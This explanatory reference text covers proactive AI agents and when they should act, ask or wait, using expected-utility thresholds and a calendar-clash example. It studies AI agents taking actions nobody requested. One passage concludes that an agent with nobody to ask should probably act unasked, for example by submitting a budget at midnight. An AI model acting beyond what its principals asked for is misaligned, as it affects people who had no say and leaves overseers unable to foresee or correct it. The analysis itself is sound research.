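# Predictability and Unrequested Help in Proactive AI Agents

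## What proactive agents do and what it means to predict them

A proactive agent is an AI system that acts without an explicit request. An ordinary chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, whereas a proactive agent keeps running between conversations. It searches the mail, calendars and chat channels that people have connected to it for something useful to do, then either tells someone or does the work itself. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) defines proactivity as anticipatory behaviour, without an explicit request, that is intended to address a user's needs, opportunities or problems. Under this definition, an agent that guesses wrong about what somebody needs is still proactive, because its behaviour only has to be intended to address a need.

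An *unrequested action* is any step an agent takes that its instructions neither state nor clearly imply. A request to book a room for ten people implies checking the number of chairs, but not ordering lunch. Standing instructions make the line harder to draw. If a manager wrote "keep my week free of clashes" in March and the assistant moves a meeting in June to avoid a clash, the move counts as requested by the manager, even if the manager has long forgotten the instruction, but not by the other people in the meeting.

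Several large companies launched such agents in 2026. On 23 June, Anthropic opened a beta of Claude Tag, which joins a company's channels in the workplace chat program Slack. *Anthropic launches Claude Tag* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as following conversations and proactively flagging updates. Google widened access to Gemini Spark on 24 July after a limited start earlier in the year, according to Sharma (2026) in *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access*. Sharma presents it mainly as a tool for handing over long tasks. Meta announced its personal agent on 8 September in *Introducing Muse* (2026). OpenAI launched dots, the always-on agents inside ChatGPT, on 29 September and extended them to subscribers who pay $20 a month on 2 December, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. By October, Anthropic had also previewed a personal agent,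 Claude Duet, which was open only to a waitlist, according to CBS News in *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*.

The investor and blogger M.G. Siegler thinks proactive products will last because they offer help without being asked. Siegler (2026) argues in *Profoundly Proactive* that people who can ask an assistant for anything often can't think what to ask, and that an agent that acts first gets them started. In Siegler's own examples, an agent sends a reminder to answer a message before the deadline stated in it, or brings up old emails that bear on a question in a current thread. Each saves perhaps five minutes on a chore that Siegler would otherwise have put off.

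### Degrees of unrequested help

Unrequested help varies in how large a change the agent makes before a person hears about it.

The lightest form of unrequested help is *noticing*, in which the agent points out a fact and leaves the rest to the person. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026), a reporter who had until then been sceptical of agents, describes setting up a dot on a phone, giving it no further input, and receiving notifications about things it had flagged. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of an unexpected rise in an internet bill. *Suggesting* goes further, in that the agent proposes an action. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, describes a launch demonstration in which a dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and offers two delivery meals with prices.

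*Preparing a draft* means doing the work and stopping just before it takes effect. OpenAI's launch post, quoted in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026), describes an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. The dot noticed, wrote the invoice, and sent it only after the tester approved.

*Acting reversibly* means changing something that a person can change back. Keverenge's list of launch examples includes dots that update a presentation when plans change, and anyone who dislikes the new slides can restore the old ones. *Acting irreversibly* means taking a step that nobody can fully undo, such as sending an email. Forlini notes that dots can send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user lets them access, although OpenAI's permission settings can require approval first.

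Oh and colleagues use a shorter scale with three levels: *prepare*, *suggest* and *execute*. Preparing ranks lowest because the agent gathers material without showing it to the person. In the scale above, the person sees the draft, and it ranks higher than a suggestion because someone looking at a finished invoice may be tempted to click "send" quickly, which a reminder to write one doesn't allow. It is also useful to split *execute* in two, because whether an action can be undone matters a good deal to the people affected.

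That last distinction is hard to draw because how reversible an action is depends on how quickly other people act on it, which the agent usually can't see. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps the organiser rearrange the shifts. Restoring a shift in the software takes one click, but a volunteer who has already found a babysitter for the new shift can't switch back so easily.

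An agent's help with a single task can also increase in stages. In the dinner demonstration, the dot first notices, then makes a suggestion, and once the user has picked a meal, it draws up the order and waits. How far people want an agent to go also depends on the work. Oh and colleagues give the example of a developer who lets an agent edit test code on its own but insists on reviewing every change to the application itself.

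### Predictability, legibility and explanation

Predictability is how well a person can say beforehand what an agent will do in a given situation. A household thermostat is very predictable, because anyone who knows it is set to 19 degrees can say what it will do when the room cools to 17.

Legibility is how well a person can tell from the agent's behaviour what it is trying to achieve. Suppose a driver slows down, switches on the indicator and drifts towards a gap at the kerb. The cyclist behind can tell that the driver wants to park. A minute earlier, the cyclist could not have said that the car would stop there, so the driver was legible but had not been predictable.

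An explanation given after an agent acts comes too late to help the user predict that action, but it can improve the user's next prediction. Suppose a bank blocks a traveller's card at a petrol station, then sends a message an hour later explaining that the card had been used to pay in two countries on the same morning. The message corrects the traveller's *mental model*, the working picture of how a system behaves that a person uses to predict it. To be useful in this way, an explanation has to contain a rule that will hold again. The traveller can plan the next trip knowing that payments in two countries in one morning may trigger a block, but couldn't do so if the message had mentioned only "unusual activity".

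A prediction can be useful without being detailed. It may be enough for colleagues to know that an assistant never writes to anyone outside the company, even if they can't foresee exactly what it will write. An agent can therefore do surprising things within a limit and still be predictable in the one respect that matters for people's plans.

An agent can also be capable without being predictable. Oh and colleagues remark that a user may consider an agent technically capable while finding its behaviour unpredictable. Predictability is also separate from annoyance. Siegler warns, surely rightly, that an agent that is too proactive will irritate people until they switch it off, but a predictable agent can also be irritating, for example if it sends a useless reminder at nine every morning.

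Proactive agents are harder to predict than request-driven software because they can act without a request. A person who makes a request chooses when the work starts and more or less knows what it will be about. Oh and colleagues distinguish work triggered by a user's request, work triggered by an outside event, and work that begins when the agent reviews the situation by itself. To predict a response to an event, a person has to know which events the agent can see. A dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps. According to the launch post that Reynar quotes, it "looks for ways to help in the background" by reading the apps its user has connected. It may act on an email that the user has not opened yet. When the agent starts from its own review, the person may not even know that there was a reason to act.

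The agent also changes over time. OpenAI advertises that dots learn what matters to their users, so a dot should behave differently in its tenth week than in its first. The underlying model may change too. Forlini reports that in November OpenAI introduced a system that routes a dot's tasks to different models, some of them cheaper to run than the one it launched with. It is unclear whether users can tell the difference, but a mental model of a dot formed in October may no longer fit in December.

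### The configurer, the user and the outsider

An agent's predictability depends on who is predicting it. Even an agent that always follows one rule is unpredictable to someone who doesn't know the rule, and people who deal with the same agent can know very different things about it.

The *configurer* is the person who chose the agent's settings, permissions and instructions. Configurers know what the agent can access and what it has permission to do there, so they can often predict the limits of its behavior, though they may rarely watch it work. The *user* gives the agent tasks and receives its help. Users learn from experience how it usually behaves and may never have seen the settings page. The *outsider* deals with the agent or its results but did not set it up. An outsider may see only a changed document or an email, and may not know that an agent was involved.

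Somebody who sets up a personal dot holds two of these roles, configurer and user, and knows about as much as anyone can. The outsiders are then the people its work affects, such as the volunteers whose shifts the organiser's dot helps to rearrange. Claude Tag divides the roles differently. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), the customer grants Claude access to selected channels and connects it to tools and data, after which anyone in the channel can give it work. One Claude serves the whole channel, and everyone there can see what it is working on. They can see less of what the configurer has permitted it to do next, so a colleague who tags Claude every day may still be an outsider to its settings.

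It is sometimes hard to say who configured an agent. Keverenge reports that when dots launched in September, they stayed off in a company's workspace until an administrator enabled them. OpenAI's December announcement describes them as on by default for Enterprise customers, while Ortiz dates that default to 13 January. Under such a default, an employee may work beside an agent that nobody in the company decided to switch on.

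### Two meetings on Wednesday

Suppose a team of eight shares a chat with an AI assistant. Marta, who leads the team, connected the assistant to everyone's calendar, let it edit entries, and instructed it to help the team stay organised. Jonas gives it tasks most days. Aisha, from the finance department, attends some of the team's meetings but has never seen the assistant's settings. On Monday evening, without being asked, the assistant finds that the budget review and a call with a supplier are both scheduled for two o'clock on Wednesday, and that four people, including Jonas and Aisha, are due at both.

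The agent could say so in the chat. It could propose a new time for the budget review, perhaps Thursday at ten, when everyone's calendar is free. Or it could move the review to that time and send everyone the new invitation.

Considered on its own, this clash is a good case for moving the meeting. If the agent only warns people, someone has to compare the calendars, write to the others and wait. If it proposes a new time, it needs answers from people who may not look at the chat before Wednesday. Moving the meeting takes nobody's time and leaves people time to adjust, and every calendar shows the new hour as free.

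Suppose further that nothing goes wrong, and Aisha is free on Thursday and even pleased with the change. Until Monday, an entry in her calendar meant that a person had set the time and would write to her before changing it. Now an entry may move overnight. The new invitation may well give a clash as the reason, which makes this move easy to understand afterwards, but Aisha still cannot tell which of two clashing meetings will move next time, how late a change can come, or whether the assistant also moves meetings for other reasons. She may start to check her calendar every morning, ask Jonas whether a meeting is really fixed, or hesitate before promising a client an hour next to a team meeting. These precautions apply to all her meetings with the team, including the many that the assistant will never move.

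*Surprise cost* is the harm an unrequested action does by making the agent harder to predict, even when the action itself is welcome. This harm varies from person to person. Marta gave the assistant permission to edit calendars and is hardly surprised when it does. Jonas has seen it tidy up before. Aisha has the least information for predicting what it will do, and a complaint from her would have to reach Marta before anything changed.

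The assistant could still change calendars if it followed a stated rule. Marta could announce that it moves internal meetings when they clash, always with a full day's notice, and never moves a meeting with outside guests. If it keeps to that, Aisha can rely on her calendar again, in a slightly different sense from before, and the team keeps the benefit. An assistant can also be unpredictable when it holds back. If it has pointed out the last ten clashes, people will probably have stopped looking for clashes themselves, and if it doesn't mention the eleventh, they will all be caught out at two o'clock on Wednesday. Even pointing out clashes, the mildest form of help, creates an expectation that the assistant can disappoint. An assistant that never volunteers anything avoids this problem but provides none of the help that Ortiz and Siegler found worth having.

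For the team, whether predictability is worth giving up help depends on how much trouble the move saves, how many people have to plan around a calendar that may change without them, and whether those people, especially Aisha, could have known beforehand that the assistant would make the move.

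## How an agent decides whether to act, ask or wait

An assistant that finds two meetings at two o'clock on Wednesday can move one of them, ask whether it should, or leave the calendar alone. It has to choose without knowing for certain whether the user wants help. Many current methods for making this choice go back to work by Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft in the 1990s. Their software estimated how likely a person was to want help, then compared the average gain or loss from each option.

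### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Microsoft Research began the Lumière project in 1993 to infer from people's behaviour in a program what they were trying to do and whether they needed help. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes how the team first tested whether human experts could do this. People with varying experience of the spreadsheet program Excel worked through a set of tasks, believing that an experimental help system was tracking them. Experts in another room were actually watching a copy of the screen and typing the advice.

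The experts could often work out what someone was attempting, but they were usually unsure, and their wrong guesses misled people. People took the wrong advice seriously and began trying out the features it mentioned. The experts took this as a sign that they had guessed right and sent more of the same advice. With practice, they became more reluctant to offer advice and began to phrase it conditionally, as "if you are trying to do x, then...".

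The team then built a prototype for Excel that covered about 40 kinds of problem. It detected signs such as a search through several menus, a sudden pause or an "undo" command, and combined them in a Bayesian network, a model that links causes to their signs through probabilities. The prototype computed how likely each problem was and, separately, how likely the user was to welcome help at that moment. When the second probability passed the user's chosen threshold, a small window opened with advice. A slider in the window adjusted the threshold, from "bother me less" to "bother me more". If the user ignored the window, it closed with a short apology.

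Only part of the Lumiere research reached the Office Assistant, the animated character that Microsoft shipped with Office 97 in January 1997. It could assign probabilities to thousands of possible user goals, but it considered only a few recent actions, kept no profile of the user's skills, and used the probabilities only after the user had asked for help. For unrequested tips, the Office team relied on a fairly simple set of rules. In *Lumiere Project*, Horvitz recalls that the researchers had worried that this would distract people. Because the Office Assistant interrupted people without weighing costs and benefits, its interruptions are poor evidence against that approach.

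### LookOut

In a *mixed-initiative interface*, either the person or the software may take the next step. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out twelve principles for designing such interfaces and illustrates them with LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's email and calendar program Outlook.

When a user opens an email, LookOut estimates the probability that the user will want to schedule something. It uses a text classifier that Horvitz trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut then does nothing, asks the user, or opens the calendar and fills in an appointment, which the user can correct before saving. On the previous section's scale of unrequested help, filling in the appointment is only preparing a draft. A wrong guess therefore wastes a few seconds of one person's time, while an assistant that moves other people's meetings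 can do more damage.

Several of the twelve principles concern uncertainty. Software should allow for the possibility that it has guessed the user's goal wrongly, and weigh the harms and benefits of acting on the guess. It should also do less when it is less certain. For example, if LookOut can't determine which day an email refers to, it opens the calendar at the most likely week and leaves the rest to the user. Another principle is to ask the user when an important uncertainty remains, while taking into account that the question may bother them needlessly. Horvitz also wanted mistakes to do little harm. A user can dismiss LookOut with a "not now", and if nobody answers its question, it withdraws after a while, waiting longer when it estimates that the user probably wants the service.

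The principle on timing is that software should consider where the user's attention is and whether acting later would be better. Horvitz measured how long people looked at a message before opening the calendar themselves. They took longer over longer messages, up to a point, and LookOut delays its offers accordingly. In *Great! The Next Step Is* (2026), Andrist, Bohus and colleagues, including Horvitz, study how a headset assistant could guide people through physical tasks such as making a badge. Giving the next instruction too early can cause confusion and errors, while giving it too late wastes time. They therefore measure how much time an assistant saves and apply a strict penalty for each premature instruction.

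The twelve principles do not include a requirement that users be able to predict what the software will do. The last principle, that software should keep learning from the user, may even make its actions harder to predict.

### The threshold for acting

The expected-utility rule, which is at the centre of Horvitz's paper, tells the agent to choose the option with the highest average value, given how likely it is that the person wants the help. Horvitz assigns a value to each of four outcomes, since the person may or may not want the help and the agent may or may not act. Two differences between these values are enough for the calculation. Let G be how much better it is to act than to wait when people want the help, and let L be how much worse it is to act than to wait when they don't. Let p be the probability that they want it. If waiting counts as zero, then

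value of acting = pG − (1 − p)L.

Acting is better than waiting when this is above zero, that is, when

p > L / (L + G).

The right-hand side is the *action threshold*, the probability above which the agent acts without asking. It depends only on the ratio of L to G. If an unwanted action does as much harm as a wanted one does good, the agent should act whenever help is more likely wanted than not. For the Wednesday clash, suppose for illustration that G is 1 and L is 4, because after an unwanted move somebody has to restore the old time and explain the mix-up to everyone. The assistant should then move the budget review if it is more than 80% sure that people want this.

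The assistant could also ask. Suppose a question costs c, the trouble of reading and answering it. Suppose too that somebody answers at once and correctly, and that the assistant moves the meeting only if the answer is yes. It then pays c every time and gains G with probability p:

value of asking = pG − c.

Asking is better than waiting when p > c/G. To compare asking with acting, note that both bring in pG, so the only difference is between paying c for certain and risking L with probability 1 − p. Acting is better when (1 − p)L < c, that is, when

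p > 1 − c/L.

If c is 0.2, the assistant should wait when p is below 0.2, ask when p is between 0.2 and 0.95, and act when p is above 0.95. When p is 0.95, acting has a 5% chance of causing a loss of 4, so its average loss is 0.2, the same as the loss from asking.

An assistant that can ask will therefore do so in many cases where it would otherwise have acted or waited. At p = 0.9, moving the meeting without asking is worth 0.5 on average, so an assistant that could only move it or wait would move it. Asking first is worth 0.7. As the burden of a question, c, increases, the assistant asks over a narrower range of p. At c = 0.8 the range disappears, because both ends are then at 0.8.

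In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model estimate how much a question would help. The model proposes questions, estimates how likely each possible answer is, and works out what it would do after each answer and how good that would be. It asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. An answer that would not change what the agent does has no value by this measure. The value of a question also depends on the stakes. In one of their tests, a correct guess at an animal earns 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earns 10, so a question that removes the same amount of doubt is worth more in the medical case. Their agent always starts from a user's request, so it chooses between asking and acting and never has to consider doing neither.

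### Adding a surprise cost

Horvitz's two differences can cover the immediate effects of an action on the user, but Horvitz does not discuss how the action affects people's ability to predict the next one. The surprise cost, which is this reference's own extension of the rule, brings this harm into the calculation, including Aisha's new doubts about her calendar. Every action that the agent takes without asking now costs an extra k, whether or not people turn out to want it:

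value of acting = pG − (1 − p)L − k.

A question is unrequested as well, but it doesn't change anyone's calendar, and c already covers the trouble it causes. The assistant should now act without asking only when

p > 1 − (c − k)/L.

With k = 0.1, half the penalty for asking a question, the threshold rises from 0.95 to 0.975. At p = 0.97, for example, moving the meeting is worth 0.85 without the surprise penalty and asking is worth 0.77, so the assistant would move it. The surprise penalty reduces the value of moving it to 0.75, so the assistant asks. With k = 0.2, the threshold reaches 1, and the assistant never acts without asking, however sure it is.

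| Surprise cost k | Asks when p is above | Acts without asking when p is above | Acts when p is above, with nobody to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.975 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | never | 0.84 |

The cut-off doesn't depend on G or L. The agent should not act without asking if the harm from surprising the user (k) is at least as large as the trouble of answering a short message (c), even if that harm is small compared with the benefit of the action.

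Using the same k for every action is a simplification. If the team leader, Marta, has announced when the assistant will move internal meetings, a move that follows her rule surprises hardly anyone, so its k is close to zero and the original threshold of 0.95 applies again. k should be much larger the first time the assistant cancels a meeting.

The calculation also assumes that asking removes the surprise, but it does so only for the person asked. If the assistant asks Marta and she agrees, Aisha's calendar still changes overnight. Asking Marta spares Aisha a surprise only when Marta says no. If the whole 0.1 penalty for surprise falls on Aisha, the threshold for acting without asking Marta rises only from 0.95 to about 0.951. To protect Aisha, the assistant has to ask her or tell her beforehand.

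### When there is nobody to ask

Suppose the assistant finds a clash at midnight between two meetings at eight the next morning, and everyone is asleep. It can then only act or wait, and it should act when

p > (L + k) / (L + G).

When nobody can answer, a surprise penalty (k) of 0.2 only raises the threshold for acting from 0.80 to 0.84, although the same penalty ruled out every unrequested move while somebody could answer. To rule out every move now, k would have to be as large as G. Surprise matters much less in this case because the alternative to acting is an unresolved clash rather than a quick question. An agent that follows this rule will therefore do most of its surprising things at night, at weekends and during holidays, when nobody is there to notice a mistake.

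Often the agent can ask later. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of methods for such decisions, that an agent that stays silent can still step in later, and that this option has value in itself. The Wednesday afternoon clash was discovered on Monday evening, so the assistant could ask on Tuesday morning. If the shorter notice adds 0.1 to the cost of the question, the assistant should move the meeting on Monday night only if p is above 0.925, or above 0.95 with a surprise cost of 0.1. These thresholds are much closer to those for asking immediately than to those for having nobody to ask. Instead of moving the meeting, the assistant could also hold the free hour on Thursday and leave the Wednesday entry in place, which would be easy to reverse.

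In Tang and colleagues' model, the agent chooses only among actions that a record of permissions allows, and only a verified act of consent can add to that record. The agent may not infer from ten accepted suggestions that it has permission to carry out the eleventh. They keep permission separate from the weighing of benefits and drawbacks because a large enough benefit could otherwise always outweigh the lack of permission.

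### How researchers now model the cost of interrupting

According to *When Should the Agent Speak?* (An, 2026), researchers rigorously modelled the downsides of interrupting people between 1999 and 2017, but their software could do little after interrupting. Researchers who have built capable agents since 2024 have mostly not drawn on those models. They have rediscovered some of the downsides, such as false alarms, mental load, breaches of social norms and computing time, but An finds no work that combines them.

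Tang and colleagues, who write about acting as well as speaking, count four separate drawbacks: interrupting somebody, asking a question, doing the wrong thing or having to undo it, and intruding on privacy. Separating them is useful because one can fall as another rises. For example, frequent requests for confirmation make wrong actions rarer but give the user more questions to answer. Their model also includes longer-term benefits that the user endorses, which could in principle include predictability, but it has no separate term for surprise.

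An agent can't directly observe how disruptive an interruption would be, so it has to estimate this from other signs. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) lists several for an assistant that works with programmers, including whether the programmer is active in the editor, how fast they are typing, whether tests are running, what is on their calendar and whether they have recently dismissed other suggestions. The disruption depends on the kind of intervention as well as its timing, and the agent can also choose to stay silent.

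*When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) points out that an intervention in a shared chat draws on the attention of several participants. In the example, four people are due at both meetings. If the assistant has to ask all four and each question costs 0.2, the total is 0.8, the point at which asking stops being worthwhile. Without a surprise cost, the assistant should then move the meeting as soon as it is more than 80% sure. The rule therefore gives the assistant more freedom to act without asking when more people would have to answer, even though their plans would change. Counting surprise for each person partly corrects this. With a surprise cost of 0.1 for each of the four, the assistant asks when p is between 0.8 and 0.9, and acts above that.

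Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, apply a threshold of Horvitz's kind in an agent built on a language model. Their agent estimates two probabilities, that the user needs help and that the user would accept it. It steps in when the probability of acceptance is at least

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + probability of need × cost of missed help).

If a false alarm is four times as bad as missed help, an agent that is certain the user needs help steps in when the probability of acceptance is at least 0.8, as in the meeting example. The threshold rises to about 0.89 if the agent puts the probability of need at 50%, and to about 0.98 at 10%. When the estimated probability of acceptance is close to the threshold, the agent reasons about the case again, more slowly. This is a sensible use of computing time, but the user sees only whether the agent spoke or stayed silent.

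### Right each time and still hard to predict

In all these models the threshold changes with the situation, as it should. In Horvitz's account, it rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action then does more harm. It falls when the screen is large, because a new window covers less of the user's work, and when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm. Tang and colleagues show more generally that a fixed threshold on the probability of need may not give the best decisions, since two actions that are equally likely to meet a need can differ in quality and risk.

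Suppose the assistant is 96% sure that the team wants it to resolve a clash. On an ordinary day, the penalty for asking is 0.2 and the threshold is 95%, so the assistant moves the meeting. On a quiet day, the penalty is 0.1 and the threshold is 97.5%, so it asks. A week later, after somebody has moved a meeting back, the assistant's estimate has dropped to 94%, so it asks even on an ordinary day. Each choice is correct under the rule, but Aisha sees the assistant handle three similar clashes differently and can't see the numbers that explain why.

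Aisha can't easily work them out from experience either. When the team is busy, the assistant has a reason to ask less often, because questions are more of a nuisance, but also a reason to ask more often, because an unwanted move does more harm. If the nuisance and the harm both double, the threshold stays the same. To predict the assistant, she would have to know how it estimates her colleagues' attention, and these estimates may change as it learns.

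The rule doesn't account for this problem because it applies to one decision at a time. Predictability depends on the whole series of decisions, so an agent can harm it by treating similar cases differently, even if each decision is the best one available. The surprise cost helps only in part. While k is less than c, it raises the threshold, but the threshold still varies with the situation. Once k reaches c, the agent never acts unasked while somebody can answer, and people can rely on that.

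An agent that follows a simple rule such as "always ask before moving a meeting" sometimes asks when it could safely have acted. In the example, the loss from asking is small, even ignoring surprise. It is 0.08 at p = 0.97 and can never exceed 0.2, the penalty for one question. If the team gains more than that from being able to trust its calendar, the simple rule is better than the flexible one. Frequent questions might change this, since the tenth question of the day is probably more annoying than the first.

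The advantage of a moving threshold depends on *calibration*, which is how closely the agent's estimates of the chance that people want help match how often they do. In one of Fu and colleagues' tests, the estimates were poorly calibrated, and a fixed threshold did better than the moving ones. A moving threshold may therefore make an agent with poor estimates less predictable without improving its decisions.

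Lumière and LookOut both let users set the thresholds, so users at least knew how cautious the software was, although they couldn't see its estimate of p. Another LookOut feature seems more useful for learning to predict what the software will do. In manual mode, a red tick could appear on its icon whenever it would have acted if allowed, and the user could point at the icon to see what it would have done. After a week of this, a user would have a fair idea of when LookOut would act and what it would do, without having had to deal with any unwanted actions. A team could run a calendar assistant in the same way before letting it move anything.

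### What people don't know to ask for

The argument so far favours asking, and perhaps waiting for a request. However, Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) argue in *Knowing Isn't Understanding* that people often cannot request the help they need most, because they don't know what they are missing. People can ask for a figure they know is missing from a report, but they can't ask for help with the report if they have never heard of the rule that requires it. An assistant that only responds to requests will fail them in the second case, even though it appears to behave well.

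Kaur and colleagues also object to mixed-initiative systems of the kind that Horvitz describes. These systems choose well among the goals they represent, but they usually treat that list of goals as complete. LookOut can be 90% sure that a user wants to schedule a meeting, but it can't estimate the probability that the meeting is pointless, because it doesn't represent that possibility. An agent that leaves out something important about the situation can be confident and well calibrated about everything it does represent and still be of little help.

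Suppose the date for submitting the budget has moved forward to Tuesday and nobody on the team has noticed. The assistant correctly infers that people want Wednesday's clash resolved, and it finds a better time for a review that will now come too late. If it learned what people want from their past requests, it would probably judge them unlikely to want a message about the submission date, since nobody has ever asked for one. Tang and colleagues describe a related difficulty. An agent sees people reject a bad suggestion, but when it stays silent it never finds out whether they needed help. An agent that learns only from accepted suggestions will come to favour moments when people accept easily and may overlook others who would have benefited.

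Even asking may fail here. The calculation above assumes that the person who answers knows whether the help is worth having, but Marta doesn't know about the new date either. If the assistant asks "Shall I move the budget review to Thursday?", she may well say yes.

This is a serious objection to an assistant that only waits for requests, but a weaker one to an assistant that asks before acting. Kaur and colleagues themselves want an agent to commit itself less when it understands less, and they say its actions must remain reversible where its understanding is weak. They also warn that an agent can overwhelm people with speculative possibilities. Their position paper contains no experiments and leaves open how an agent could tell that it is missing something.

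The thresholds similarly imply that a large benefit is a reason to speak up much more often, but not to act without asking as long as somebody can answer. Help that nobody knew to ask for can be very valuable. If G is 10 instead of 1 and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold for asking, c/G, falls from 0.2 to 0.02. The assistant should then mention the submission date even if it thinks there is only a small chance that anyone needs to know it. In this case it should state the date, not just offer to move a meeting. The threshold for acting without asking, 1 − c/L, stays at 0.95 because it does not depend on G.

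But when the agent has nobody to ask, the action threshold falls from 0.80 to about 0.29, and a surprise penalty of 0.2 raises it only to 0.30. If an assistant discovers at midnight that the budget is due at eight, and it has permission to submit the finished draft, it should probably do so.

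## How well current agents judge when help is wanted

An action threshold works well only if the agent accurately estimates whether its help is wanted. An assistant that moves a meeting whenever it is more than 80% sure that people want this will cause trouble if it is right only half the time. LookOut, Horvitz's scheduling add-on, only had to estimate whether the user wanted to schedule something. An agent built on a language model sees much more of a person's work and could offer almost any kind of help, so it can be wrong in many more ways. In tests, such agents usually err by stepping in too early or doing too much.

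### From observation to offer

An agent first needs a record of what is happening. On a desktop computer, this is a stream of events, such as opening a file, copying some text or receiving an email. Software turns each event into a short description, and the agent reads the latest few. Some agents also use sensors. In *ProAgent* (2025), 20 people judged the help that one such agent gave them. From their comments, the researchers concluded that an agent shouldn't offer help merely because something relevant is nearby, since a person walking past a pharmacy, for example, may have no errand there.

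The agent then decides whether to step in. In the simplest design, a language model reads the events and either writes a proposed task or leaves the answer blank to stay silent. The model therefore runs at every check, even when it proposes nothing. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a desktop demonstration that checks every 15 seconds, or 240 times an hour. Other designs first run a small model that needs little compute, called a *trigger*, and run the language model only when the trigger fires.

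Finally, the agent chooses what help to give, using recent events, its memory of the user and whatever it looks up. Some agents do this before they decide whether to speak. ProAct, the system described in *Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), works while the user is away. If the user has just scheduled a project review, ProAct may predict a need for progress figures and collect them. It then sends the result at once, keeps it for a later reply, or stores it without telling the user.

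An agent may make an unwanted suggestion because it misread an event, misjudged the moment or chose the wrong kind of help. The user sees only the suggestion, so they can't easily learn what the agent will do next time.

### Training agents to step in

In *Proactive Agent*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) created a dataset and a test that several later studies reuse in whole or in part. They recorded what people did on their computers while coding, writing and dealing with daily life. There were too few recordings to train a model, so the team used them as examples for a simulation. One program invented further events, another played the user, and an agent proposed tasks. The simulation produced 6,790 events for training, and the team kept 233 real ones for the test.

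The team also needed to know which proposals people would accept, so they had nine language models suggest tasks for each event and showed five of the suggestions to three annotators. The annotators accepted or rejected each suggestion, or rejected all of them if the events gave no reason to offer anything. The team used these labels to train a *reward model*, which predicts the human verdict. It agreed with the annotators in about 92% of new cases. GPT-4o could not replace it, because GPT-4o approved every unneeded offer in the test. The team then trained two small language models on the simulated events and used the reward model to grade their proposals.

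Fu and colleagues, whose two-probability threshold the previous section described, wanted their agent to learn realistic probabilities as well as good proposals. For each training event, a larger model estimated the probability that the user needed help and the probability that the user would accept it. Each example scored one point if the user would have accepted the help, minus the squared error of each estimate. If the user didn't need help, a 90% estimate of need lost 0.81 points, while a 60% estimate lost only 0.36. They trained the small model on the 1,800 highest-scoring examples, so it mostly saw cases in which the larger model had not been confidently wrong.

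Simulated users are a weak point of this kind of training. For *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 500 hours of real computer use, mostly by students, and marked the moments when people turned to an AI chatbot. Training a small Llama model on 741 of these real examples raised its accuracy at picking such moments from 57.3% to 74.0%. The same number of simulated examples raised it only to 62.1%.

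Part of the reason may be that people ask for help in bursts. The team measured this by comparing the average gap between requests, μ, with the standard deviation of the gaps, σ:

burstiness = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ).

The score is −1 for perfectly regular requests, about 0 for requests at random times, and close to 1 for bursts of requests separated by long gaps. Real users' requests scored 0.787. When a language model decided whether a user would ask at each of the same candidate times, the resulting requests scored only 0.166.

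### Precision, recall and false alarms

Suppose the team's assistant checks the shared chat 100 times in a week. People would welcome help at 20 of these checks but not at the other 80.

| | Help wanted | Help not wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant offers help | 15 | 10 |
| Assistant stays silent | 5 | 70 |

*Precision* is the share of offers that people wanted, here 15 out of 25, or 60%. *Recall* is the share of wanted help that the assistant offered, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. Researchers often combine the two in the *F1 score*, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or about 67% here.

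The *false-alarm rate* usually means the share of moments when help is unwanted at which the assistant offers it anyway, which is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. Lu and colleagues instead use the term for the share of offers that people didn't want, which is 10 out of 25, or 40%. This equals 100% minus precision. Later papers that use their test define the term the same way, so a "false-alarm rate of 50%" in these papers means that half of the offers were unwelcome. It doesn't measure how often the agent disturbs someone who wants to be left alone.

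The F1 score leaves out the 70 checks at which the assistant was right to stay silent, so agents that always offer help score higher than they should. If people want help at half of the moments in a test, an agent that offers it every time has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 67%.

The best model in the 2024 study did almost exactly this. It had a precision of 49.8%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 66.5%. Since it missed no need for help, all its errors were unwanted offers. Its accuracy was 50.7%, so it made these errors at 49.3% of all events. They were also 50.2% of its offers, so it must have offered help at about 98% of events. Training had improved the offers somewhat but had hardly taught the model to withhold them.

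More recent models are better at this. When Liu and colleagues ran the same test on Claude Opus 4.7, precision was 65.7%, recall 85.9% and F1 74.4%. Fu and colleagues report an F1 score of 86.6% for their small model, with 23% of its offers unwanted. They used a panel of three language models to grade it. Their figures for GPT-4o and several other models are identical to those from 2024, which came from the older reward model, so some of the difference may be due to the grading. The improvement still seems real, because human experts' grades gave the small model an F1 score of 84.9%.

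### Where the right answers come from

To score an agent, researchers need to know when help was actually wanted, and each way of finding out has its own weakness.

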